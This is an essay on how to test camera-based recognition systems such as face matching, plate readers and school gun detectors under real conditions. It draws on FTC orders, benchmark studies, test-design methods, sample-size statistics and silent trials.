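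Even so, employees recorded thousands of bad matches, and the FTC found other likely errors from location alone. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx, New York, uploaded a photograph that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. These were nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000. A simple rule that flagged distant matches could have revealed the problem within days.

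Employees acted on some of the false matches. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal that the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended more than three years earlier. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. But the pilot was large if the complaint is right that a single photograph set off alerts in more than 130 stores within five days.

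### What the Rite Aid order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It also set conditions for any face recognition after the ban and for other biometric surveillance in the meantime. Rite Aid would have to test a system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, and get consent from the people whose faces or other data it used in the tests.

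The FTC requires Rite Aid to test the system under conditions that "materially replicate" those of actual use, including the part that employees play. Rite Aid must measure how often the output is wrong by checking it against other evidence, such as identity documents. It must also look for the causes of errors and for differences in error rates by race, sex, age and disability. It may not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate.

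The requirement to include employees would catch errors that testing the software alone would miss, such as those Sainsbury's blamed on its staff.

The order also requires Rite Aid each month to remove from its watchlist any image that has contributed to two or more wrong outputs. Under that rule, the Bronx photograph would probably have been removed by the middle of June.

Rite Aid never tested face recognition under the terms of the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which dates from February 2024. *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the chain closed its last shops in October 2025, when the order's ban on the technology still had more than three years to run. The order doesn't bind other retailers, though they can copy the test it sets out.

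### Millions of faces from 100,000 people

The FTC's case against IntelliVision, announced in December 2024, was about advertising. The company claimed that its face recognition software was among the most accurate in the industry and worked equally well for all groups. Mondaq's *Face Value* reports that the software's error rates differed between groups and that it ranked outside the top 100 in NIST's tests.

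IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC alleged that the images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company had created variants of those images. Changing the lighting or angle of a photograph can help in training, but it adds no information about how faces differ from person to person.

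The FTC's *Decision and Order* in this case prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless competent and reliable tests support them. For each test, the company must document the method, the results, the number of images and of different people in them, and any changes to the images. It must also keep information that contradicts the results. The FTC approved the final order 5-0, and the order lasts at least 20 years.

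This order protects against bad software much less than Rite Aid's does. If IntelliVision stops advertising its accuracy, it can sell an untested product. When it does test, it doesn't have to use images like a customer's or publish the results. Still, the documentation list is a good one for buyers to send to any vendor.

The FTC's orders against Rite Aid and IntelliVision could still change. In July 2025, the White House directed the FTC to review all its final orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the first action under that directive. The FTC's head of consumer protection said it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That argument fits the Rite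 Aid and IntelliVision cases poorly, because the FTC accused Rite Aid of harming customers and IntelliVision of making false claims.

### Which rules require a test on site

Most existing rules apply to the product or to a single alert. The table shows how close each rule comes to requiring a test in the setting where the system will be used.

| Rule or scheme | What it requires | Test at the place of use? |
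|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid order | Error rates before use and every year | Conditions must match those of use |
| IntelliVision order | Tests that support advertised claims | No |
| Queensland traffic regulation | A test after installation, repairs or software changes | Yes, but to the manufacturer's specifications |
| State laws on plate alerts | Verification before police act | No |
| EU AI Act | Tests of high-risk systems before sale | No |
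| NIST face recognition tests | Nothing, since vendors take part voluntarily | No |
| US vehicle safety standards | The maker's own certification | No |

Red Banyan lists Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky as states whose laws require police to verify a plate alert, and notes that California's does not. Verification works well against misreads, as in Roseville, but not against outdated listings, like those in Los Angeles, unless officers also check that the car is still wanted. A law can also require police to verify each alert without requiring them to count how many are wrong.

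The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics chosen in advance, make them accurate enough for their intended purpose, and state their accuracy in the instructions. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including remote face identification, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

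The Act also requires developers to consider the setting in which customers will use the system, and requires customers to monitor how it works. But it doesn't require a separate accuracy test at each site. The developer defines the intended purpose, so a company like Flock could state its accuracy for low, close cameras only, which would at least warn a city with high cameras. The list of high-risk uses doesn't name gun detectors or plate readers, so the accuracy duties may not apply to them.

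US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal examiner checks before launch whether driving software recognises a stopped school bus, and the regulator usually steps in after something has gone wrong, as it did with Waymo. The EU requires approval before sale, with tests on a track and sometimes on public roads. Neither approach can cover every road a car will drive on, so companies have to choose examples to test.

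### Cost, delay and tests that go out of date

A vendor with thousands of customers can pay for one large test and publish the results. This answers what is probably the strongest argument against mandatory tests, that small buyers can't afford them. Oak Park, a village with eight plate readers, can't hire a national laboratory, but it would only have to check whether its own cameras perform about as well as the vendor's results. Rite Aid had already paid for a pilot and could have measured its false alerts for little more than the staff time needed to check them.

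Delay is a more serious objection to testing when a system might save lives, since a school that spends six months testing a gun detector goes without one during that time. But a large district takes months to connect thousands of cameras anyway, and it can test the detector on the first few while it installs the rest.

Tests also go out of date. If a new release introduces a fault, as happened with Waymo's school bus fault, an annual test like the one in the Rite Aid order could miss it for most of a year. Queensland's rule is better because it requires a new test after every software change. Repeating a test need not cost much if the buyer keeps a set of labelled images from its own cameras and runs each new version on them, though privacy law may limit how long it can keep them, as in Victoria.

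A poor test can also do harm, because people may treat it as proof that the system works. Brown and Raj explain that Queensland law presumes a detection camera was operating correctly. The state's rules tie that presumption to tests that follow the manufacturer's own specifications. A driver who contests a seatbelt fine therefore has to challenge that presumption without access to the camera's error rate.

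## What must a test contain to catch such failures?

Developers usually test a recogniser by setting aside some of their labelled images before training and running the finished model on them. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports such a test of a weapon detector on 2,191 images, 444 of which showed no weapon. The detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of its detections were right. It had done almost equally well on the images used to monitor training, and the researchers took this as confirmation that it generalises well.

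The result is weak evidence about how the detector would perform in a school corridor, because images from one collection tend to come from the same sources and show similar scenes, though it does show that the detector hadn't just memorised its training images. The mix of images was also unlike anything a real camera records, since four in five showed a weapon. If each of those showed exactly one, the detector raised about 95 false alarms. These could all have come from the 444 harmless images, in which case up to one in five of those images set off an alarm, or they could all have been stray marks in images that also contained a weapon, in which case no harmless image did. A school would want to know which it was, but couldn't work that out from the precision alone.

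### How far scores fall on new images

For years, researchers ranked image classifiers by their scores on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, following the original process as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels. On the 10,000 new images, accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop.

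The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If developers had tuned their models to the old test images, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a benchmark like this can help a buyer choose between two models, but a score of 83% on it doesn't predict how often the chosen model will be right on other images.

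Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied the images in *ObjectNet*. They had people photograph household objects at home, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle chosen at random. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet, although most of the objects were centred and unobstructed.

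Part of this drop may have another cause, according to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), which develops a criticism from *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). The models had learned from pictures of single objects, whereas ObjectNet often shows cluttered rooms, so a model could correctly name something other than the intended object and still be marked wrong. This is a fair objection to the size of the drop, but a model used in a cluttered room could have the same problem.

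Both of these test sets consist of photographs that people took by hand. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets from actual applications, where the test data differ from the training data in a way that users would meet, such as coming from a new camera or hospital. Four of the ten show the pattern for images.

| Task | What was new in the test | Familiar setting | New setting |
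|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in wildlife camera photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding tumour tissue | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat | Countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Naming land use in satellite images | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% |

The wildlife score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The satellite score is accuracy in the region where the model did worst. For wheat and satellite images, the comparison model was also trained on images from the new setting, and the researchers tested both models there. The drop therefore can't be due to wheat being harder to see in some countries.

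Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which performance dropped, but they also examined some in which it didn't, including object recognition for driving in different places. So a new site doesn't always make a recogniser worse, but a score from the old site can't show whether it will. Training methods intended to prevent the drop mostly didn't help.

All these models are old. Newer ones generally handle unfamiliar images much better, but their weaknesses are less uniform. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on deliberately difficult images, such as computer-generated green dogs stretching in the fog. CLIP, a widely used family of models, named only 38.25% of the generated animals correctly, while the newer SigLIP2 did best in nearly every test. Versions of CLIP that developers had trained to resist manipulated images did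 worse than ordinary CLIP on unaltered but difficult photographs. A vendor's claim that its model is "robust" is therefore of little use unless the vendor specifies what the model can withstand.

The researchers chose the images to cause failures and did not test the newest commercial models, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. But vendors' scores on easier tests may be no more informative. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for vision-language models still consist of everyday photographs with generic questions, and that performance may fall sharply with unusual lighting or viewpoints.

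### Building a test for a school gun detector

A buyer that can't rely on a benchmark must decide what to include in its own test. The procedure below, illustrated with a school gun detector, would suit most cameras.

**A test must state how alerts will be used and what harm each error could do.** The school should write down who acts on an alert and what they do. A false alarm could send armed officers towards a student, and a missed gun could leave teachers too little time to lock their classroom doors. The school should also decide what counts as an error before the test, because people will be tempted to settle such questions in the product's favour afterwards. A replica in a student's hand probably ought to raise an alert, since nobody can tell it from a real gun on camera. Detecting an officer's holstered pistol is correct, but nobody needs an alert about it.

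**A test needs a list of what the cameras will see.** *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) describes a scene as a list of features, each with a set of possible values, and rules out impossible combinations such as a child and a suitcase in the same seat. The same method could be used for a school, where the features could be the place (corridor, entrance, car park, sports field), the light, the season, the camera's height and distance, the number of people and what they are wearing. Winter matters because people wear gloves and thick coats and it gets dark early.

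Testing one difficulty at a time isn't enough, because disturbances such as bad weather and sensor faults often occur together (*TestifAI*, 2026). A detector might cope with dusk alone and with a distant camera alone but fail when the two are combined. Six features of a scene with four values each give 4,096 combinations, which is too many to stage. But a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values at least once, for example every type of light at every distance.

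A test should include **look-alike objects**, which are harmless things that resemble the target. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) warned that phones, keys and wallets could be an important source of false alarms. DaSCI's *Weapon Detection* describes a set of images published the same year to address this problem. It contains pistols and knives, along with phones, banknotes, purses and cards that people hold in a similar way. SCI2S's *Weapons detection for security and video surveillance* reports fewer false alarms after researchers added a second step that compares these objects with one another.

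Testers should film objects found in schools that a detector could mistake for guns, such as umbrellas, instruments, snack bags, cordless drills and theatre props, as well as empty hands. Filming the same student in the same spot with a bag, without it, and then with a finger extended, under two kinds of lighting, would show what the detector is reacting to. That comparison could have settled the disagreement over whether light on the bag or the position of the hand caused the Kenwood alert.

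**A test needs real targets in difficult positions.** Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *CCTV-Gun* that guns on security video are usually small, often partly hidden and hard to tell from other small objects. They consider it vital to test detectors on a different dataset from the one used for training. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) lists shadow, poor image quality and hands covering the gun as causes of misses. An actor holding up a replica near a camera would test none of these conditions. The school should stage scenes with these conditions when the building is empty and tell the police beforehand.

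**The test must include things outside the label set.** A camera will capture things the system has no label for, like the badger that was misidentified as a skunk. At a school, these might be a mascot in costume, a floor-cleaning machine or a spider on the lens. The correct result is no alert, or "unknown" if the system can report that.

**A test should cover each group separately.** Volunteers who differ in skin colour, sex, height and clothing should carry the same objects past the same cameras. The test should also include students who use crutches or have a prosthetic arm. The school can check whether the people who receive alerts treat students differently by showing them matching clips of different volunteers and asking what they would do.

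The test should cover the whole alert chain. The school should send a staged alert to everyone who would receive a real one, have the reviewers cancel it, and check each person's phone ten minutes later. The check should show, for example, whether the principal can still open the picture without seeing that it was a false alarm. Another drill should cover a reviewer who doesn't answer.

The results might go into a table like this one.

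| Item | How to stage it | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | At the ear, at the waist, and pointed at a friend for a photograph | Any alert, and the highest score in the clip |
| Umbrellas | Folded, carried level and pointed forwards | Any alert, by angle to the camera |
| Instruments | In the case, while playing, and against the shoulder | Any alert, and what reviewers decide |
| Snack bags | Flat and crumpled, in sunlight and lamplight | Any alert, by lighting |
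| Hand positions | Empty hands, with a finger extended and near a pocket | Any alert, compared with the same pose holding a bag |
| Dusk | All the items above, with outdoor lamps on and off | Change in false alarms and misses from daytime |
| Distant cameras | A replica and a phone at increasing distances | The distance at which the detector starts to miss the replica |
| Replica guns | In full view, half covered by a hand, and in shadow | Whether an alert comes, and after how many seconds |
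| Cancelled alerts | A false alarm sent to all recipients | What each phone shows, and who still calls the police |

The score is worth recording even when there is no alert, because a phone that scores just below the threshold would cause false alarms if somebody lowered the threshold. Testers also need to use the settings planned for daily use. The weapon detector with 94.3% precision, for example, is part of a system that applies an additional confidence filter and checks several frames, so testing the detector alone doesn't measure how often the system would raise an alarm.

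### Which failures would such a test have caught?

The next table applies the same procedure to the main cases. An item counts as foreseeable if testers could have identified it from the site, the users, the rules or research already published. Hindsight can make an item look obvious, so these classifications are judgements, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Test item that would have exposed it | Foreseeable? | Would a test on images have caught it? |
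|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorillas" in Google Photos | Pictures of people, scored by skin colour | Yes | Yes |
| Brake lights reported as a fire | Red lights at night, seen through a window | Yes | Yes |
| Badger reported as a skunk | Animals of each country where the camera is sold | Yes | Yes |
| Misread plates in Roseville | Plates filmed from the planned height and distance | Yes | Yes |
| The alert at Kenwood | Handheld objects and bare hands in evening light | Yes | Yes |
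| The clarinet in Oviedo | Instruments in odd poses, shown to reviewers | Partly | Only with reviewers |
| The arrest of Alvi Choudhury | Searches for people who aren't on file | Yes | Only with officers judging the candidates |
| The Uber crash in Tempe | A person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crossing | Yes | Only with video and the full driving software |
| Waymo's cars and school buses | Long stops near a bus, repeated with each release | Yes | No: driving decisions |
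| The plate 34 10 DTM | An incomplete plate entered on the hotlist | Partly | No: data |
| Recovered cars in Los Angeles | A sample of hotlist entries checked with the agencies that made them | Yes | No: data |
| Bus lane tickets in New York | Legal parking and the warning period on each route | Yes | No: configuration |
| The police response at Kenwood | A drill with a cancelled alert | Yes | No: communication |
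| Matt Arnold at Sainsbury's | Staff matching an alert to a customer in a busy shop | Yes | No: communication |

In six of the fourteen cases, no set of test images, however large or varied, would have been enough to catch the failure. For Sainsbury's, this conclusion relies on the companies' account. Tests for these faults often take less work than image tests. Checking a few hundred hotlist entries takes some phone calls, and a drill with a cancelled alert takes an afternoon.

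The two items marked "partly" were only partly foreseeable. Anyone could have expected typing errors on a hotlist, but hardly anyone would have thought of a manufacturer's plate with two small digits in the middle. A school might well have tested a clarinet, but probably not with a player in camouflage.

### Can generated images replace real ones?

Image generators can supply thousands of scenes that would be dangerous or tedious to stage, but a detector can perform better or worse on generated images than it would on real ones.

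Test scores on generated pictures can be far higher than scores on real photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev got 95.5% right on further pictures from that generator but only 19.3% on real photographs. The same type of network trained on real photographs got 73.0% right on real photographs. A vendor that trains and tests a gun detector with pictures from the same generator could therefore report an excellent score for a product that performs poorly on real images.

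The models tested in *What's in Common?* (2025) generally did worse on generated scenes than on real ones. The researchers used unusual backgrounds and proportions in the generated scenes, including a rubber duck as large as a remote control, and suggest that these may be unlike anything in the models' training data. A detector that fails on such a picture may still work well in a real room.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examined how badly performance on generated and real images can diverge. They made 32,200 generated counterparts to ImageNet photographs and deliberately built a classifier that was wrong on up to 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the real ones. This is possible because a flexible model can behave in any way on images that the generator never produces. Adding more generated images doesn't help,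 because those images would still be missing.

Such a classifier would have to be built deliberately. Among models with ordinary training, those that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. Generated images can therefore help a developer compare versions of a detector, but Odunlami and colleagues still advise rigorous validation on real data. I think people also need to look at the generated images before counting errors, because if a generator draws a phone with something like a trigger, a gun alert is hardly a mistake. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of automatic test generation, describes manual inspection as one way to check that test images make sense.

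Digitally altered images can also show which real tests are worth the effort. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print. For 44 classifiers, they added digital blur, noise and similar corruptions to the originals and ranked the images by how low the correct label's score fell. They then checked which images the classifiers got wrong after rephotographing under fairly mild conditions.

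| Images chosen for the real test | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% (expected) | 20% | 20% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores on the original | 58% | 36% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores after digital corruption | 67% | 45% |

A school could similarly darken and blur its own pictures of phones and umbrellas on a computer, see which come closest to setting off an alert, and stage those first. But more than half of the failures with prints were outside the chosen fifth, so some of the staged tests should use images that look safe on the computer.

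### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It deals with unreasonable risk from a function that engineers have specified inadequately or that doesn't perform well enough. Uber's car had both problems in Tempe. Its specification made no allowance for jaywalkers, and its recognition software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg.

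The standard sorts situations into four areas by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Here are the four areas for a school's gun detector.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Phones that the detector ignored in the test | Objects that nobody tested but the detector would ignore |
| Unsafe | A clarinet held like a rifle, since Oviedo | A harmless object that will set off an alarm next year |

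Engineers try to shrink the unsafe areas. They can correct a known hazard or restrict the system's use, but they first have to find the unknown ones. Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes finding them as a priority of the standard. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the maker then has to show that the car behaves safely in known situations and that further unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. Engineers have to repeat this process because each correction can create new hazards, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

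ISO (2019), the standard's forerunner, included an example of how to set and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic braking, an idea that would be useful for other cameras. Uber, by contrast, dealt with false alarms by delaying the brakes for a second. A school that had to state how many false alerts per month it would accept would find it harder to say, after every false alarm, that the system had worked as intended.

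Another is foreseeable misuse, which means engineers have to consider what people will do with the product even if the instructions forbid it. Ansys gives the example of a distracted driver who misses a warning. A principal who forwards a cancelled alert is another good example. Under this principle, her departure from the procedure wouldn't end the inquiry, since the designers should have expected somebody to depart from it.

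ISO (2022) also has separate chapters on a recommendation for release and on observation during operation. Somebody has to decide from the evidence whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the system has to be monitored once it is in use. In several of the cases above, such as Rite Aid's face matching, it is hard to find anyone who did either.

The standard is less helpful on how much testing is enough. It offers a framework for an argument, but its users must still decide what probability counts as "sufficiently unlikely". It also applies only to road vehicles, so a school or a police force would be adopting it voluntarily, probably without a safety engineer.

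### Do lists catch only yesterday's failures?

A critic could object that such testing only prepares for failures that have already happened. After the false alarm in Oviedo, testers may add clarinets to their tests, but a hockey stick could cause the next one. As Boris Katz, one of ObjectNet's creators, told MIT News, "You can't view an object from every angle and in every context."

Vendors can also train a detector on a published list until it passes, without making it any better at other objects. To guard against this, ObjectNet's terms forbid developers to train on its images, and each image has a thin red border so that anyone can search for copies in training data. A buyer can guard against it more simply by keeping its own test images secret.

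The same kinds of failure recur more often than the objection implies, though it is right about individual objects. Image software confused Black people with apes or other primates in 2015 and again in 2021. Outdated hotlists caused wrong stops in Oak Park before the audit in Los Angeles. Twelve of the fourteen items in the table of cases were foreseeable by the standard used there, which suggests that the main problem so far has been that nobody ran the necessary tests. A test list will also stay useful for longer if it names kinds of object, such as "long things that people carry", rather than single objects, such as a clarinet.

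Testers can also search for failures that nobody has listed. Sorokin and Friedl do this with rendered car interiors. Their software starts with random scenes and asks a vision-language model questions about each one, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Because the software built the scene, it can check the answers. It keeps the scenes that produced the worst answers, while favouring scenes unlike those it has already tried. It then changes a feature or combines two scenes, and repeats the process. This search produced a failure rate up to ten times that of random scenes.

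That rate measures how well the search works. It doesn't estimate how often the model fails in a real car, because the software deliberately searches for cases where the model fails. The search is also limited to features that somebody has modelled. It could discover that a particular pose in dim light hides a seat belt, but it could not have tested a driver holding a clarinet unless somebody had modelled the clarinet.

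Image generators are less restricted. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports a method that found 20–100% more relevant failures in classifiers and detectors than earlier methods, with images that people rated as more realistic. These failures still have to be confirmed with a real camera. If a generated picture of a student with a folded music stand sets off a gun detector, a tester can film a student with a real music stand.

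Students may be better than any software at finding harmless things that set off the detector, because they know what they carry, how they hold it, and what they'll wear on themed dress-up days. A school could invite a few dozen of them to spend an afternoon trying to trigger the detector with what they have in their bags and lockers, with the police informed and the automatic notifications switched off.

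## How large must a test be, and what can only a trial on site show?

A list of what to test doesn't specify how many times to try each item. A detector that doesn't react to one umbrella may still react to one in 100 or one in three, and a single try isn't enough to show which. Medical researchers have long used a simple rule for tests that produce no errors, and it also works for cameras.

### The rule of three

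If $n$ independent trials show no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. With an error rate of $p$, the chance of getting through all $n$ trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3,$$

$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \text{ for small } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

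*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. Published series of keyhole operations had reported no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series were small, so the true rate could have been as high as 0.4% for the largest and 12% for the smallest.

A test with a few errors needs a larger number than 3. For $k$ errors, the limit is $m/n$, where $m$ solves

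$$e^{-m}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{m^i}{i!} = 0.05.$$

| Errors in $n$ trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate is below about | 3.0/n | 4.7/n | 6.3/n | 7.8/n | 10.5/n | 17.0/n |

These limits hold only if somebody would have noticed an error. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many cases the study covered, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the events. In Oak Park, for example, a count of complaints would have given zero errors.

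### Three days or 285

Suppose Baltimore County wanted to show that its gun detector raises fewer than one false alarm a day across all 9,500 cameras. That is a rate of one per 9,500 camera-days, so the test needs 3 × 9,500 = 28,500 camera-days without a false alarm. The district could run 100 cameras for 285 days, or all 9,500 for three days.

These two tests give the same statistical limit but cover very different conditions. The three-day test in September would include no winter coats, no early darkness and probably no concert or themed dress-up day, and the weather would be much the same at every camera. The 285-day test would cover most of a year but only about 1% of the camera positions, so it would probably leave out the camera that filmed Taki Allen.

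A better plan would be to run 950 cameras on 30 days spread over the year, which also gives 28,500 camera-days. The district should pick the days at random, because deliberately choosing eventful days would skew the estimate of the average rate. It should test concerts and dress-up days separately.

A trial of the software need not be expensive. The Baltimore Banner puts the district's contract at $2.6 million for three years, or about $91 per camera per year. At that rate, running the software on 100 cameras for 285 days would cost about $7,000, although a vendor might charge more for a small trial.

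Counting video frames instead of camera-days would make almost any test look enormous. A camera that processes ten frames a second produces 864,000 a day, so a vendor could claim millions of trials within a week. But successive frames show nearly the same thing, and a detector that ignores an umbrella in one frame will probably ignore it in the next. If each clip has $m$ frames, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same clip, then $n$ frames are worth only about

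$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.9, 300 clips of 100 frames each contain 30,000 frames but are worth only about 333 trials.

Camera-days aren't fully independent either. A lamp that looks like a gun barrel at dusk can cause a false alarm on the same camera every evening, while the next camera never has one. The test therefore needs many cameras as well as many days.

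A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. A system that raises one false alarm every four days on average easily meets the district's requirement, but it would get through a three-day test without a false alarm only 47% of the time. The district could instead run all its cameras for nearly eight days and accept up to three false alarms. This test would give the same assurance, and the same system would pass it 87% of the time.

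Baltimore County's system would almost certainly have failed either test. If the students' lawyer is right that it produces 12 false alerts a day, it would have produced about 36 in three days.

### What 300 staged guns can show

Measuring how often the detector misses guns requires a separate test, because an ordinary day of camera footage contains no guns. If actors carry replicas past the cameras 300 times and the detector reports every one, the miss rate is below about 1%. If it misses three, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 2.6%.

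That limit applies to the whole mix of scenes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three can also give limits for subgroups, such as age groups, each with its own $n$. If only 30 of the 300 walks are at dusk, the miss rate at dusk could still be about 10%. Showing a rate below 1% in each of ten conditions would take 3,000 walks, or about 100 hours at two minutes each. The walks should also involve many actors and several replicas, since 300 walks by one person in one coat are closer to a single trial than to 300 separate ones.

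### Setting the threshold

Testers can compare thresholds on the same recordings if the system stores every score, including those too low to trigger an alert.

The first is **how many alerts staff can check**. At Kenwood, the review took about two minutes. If a safety office can spend an hour a day on reviews, it can handle 30 alerts. The threshold must be high enough to keep the daily number below that, and should keep it well below, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. Even if 30 alerts come at random times over eight hours, there is a 12% chance that the next one arrives within two minutes of the last, while the reviewers are still busy.

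For traffic cameras, a small change in the threshold can create a lot of work. The Queensland Audit Office's 2024 figures, from nine portable cameras and 12 fixed lanes, imply that the camera company's staff did about 7,400 reviews a day. At ten seconds each, that is about 20 hours of work. Only 1.3% of the software's assessments went to these reviewers, so sending them 2.6% would double their work.

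The second is **the harm from each kind of error**. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

$$c_M\,\Delta M > c_F\,\Delta F,$$

where $\Delta M$ is the number of misses it prevents, $\Delta F$ the number of false alarms it adds, and $c_M$ and $c_F$ the harm from one of each. The National Physical Laboratory's results for British police face searches show how quickly the balance changes. The last two columns give the lowest ratio of $c_M$ to $c_F$ at which each step is worthwhile.

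| Threshold lowered | Misses prevented per 1,000 searches for people on file | False results added per 1,000 searches for people not on file | Ratio if half of the people are on file | Ratio if one in ten is on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 21 | 190 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 65 | 590 |

A police force that considers a missed suspect ten times as bad as a wrong candidate should choose a match threshold of 0.80 if half of the people it searches for are on file, but 0.85 if only one in ten is. The force therefore has to estimate that share from its own searches before it can use the laboratory's results.

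A false gun alert does less harm if everyone respects its cancellation, so a school should make sure that cancellations work before it lowers the detection threshold.

### Running the system without acting on it

In a silent trial, the system runs at the real site, but the people who would normally act on its outputs don't see them. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, recommends such trials because they show how a model performs when conditions differ from those in training, without affecting decisions about patients.

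A children's hospital in Toronto found a serious fault this way. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier meant to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. From August to December 2020, doctors treated their patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the classifier's outputs. The team later compared these with the decisions about surgery.

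On images held back from the original collection, the classifier scored a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, the rate fell to 50%, the same as guessing. At the chosen threshold, the classifier reported an obstruction in all 523 cases, so its recall was 100%.

The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the classifier this information barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the figure rose to about 85%. Because they had used the trial's images to find this fix, they retrained the classifier and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached 91–92%.

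A larger test on the original collection could not have revealed this fault, because all the images would have been in the old format. Video from a school's cameras could differ from a vendor's test footage in a similar way, for example in how heavily it is compressed.

The second trial also showed that, at the chosen threshold, the classifier found 97–99% of the obstructed kidneys but correctly cleared only slightly more than half of the others. The researchers had aimed for a recall of 90%, because misses would be particularly harmful. A hospital could use that result to decide whether a higher threshold would be safe.

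At a school, the system should store each alert with its clip, score, time, camera and software version. Two people who don't work for the vendor should label the clips without seeing the scores, and a third should settle disagreements. They should also label a random sample of footage without alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly suggests using agreement among several experts as the reference where individual experts often disagree.

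A real gun might appear during the trial, and a school could hardly justify ignoring it. One trained person with authority to call the police could therefore watch the alerts live, while nobody else receives them.

Volunteers make it possible to count misses in a face matching trial. The FDP's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018), a set of questions from a German political party to the government, describes a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Software from three makers used the station's existing cameras to compare people in marked areas with photographs of 275 volunteers. The trial ran from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, according to the German government's reply, Bundesregierung (2018), so it covered every season.

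EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool* describes an earlier German police field test in which lighting and quick movements strongly affected recognition. The police tested cameras and software together, and the system that combined them best won.

A silent trial can't show how people will behave. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure a system's accuracy and reliability but can't directly show whether the system reduces staff workload. A silent trial also would not have shown what the Kenwood principal would do with a cancelled alert, because testing that requires a drill.

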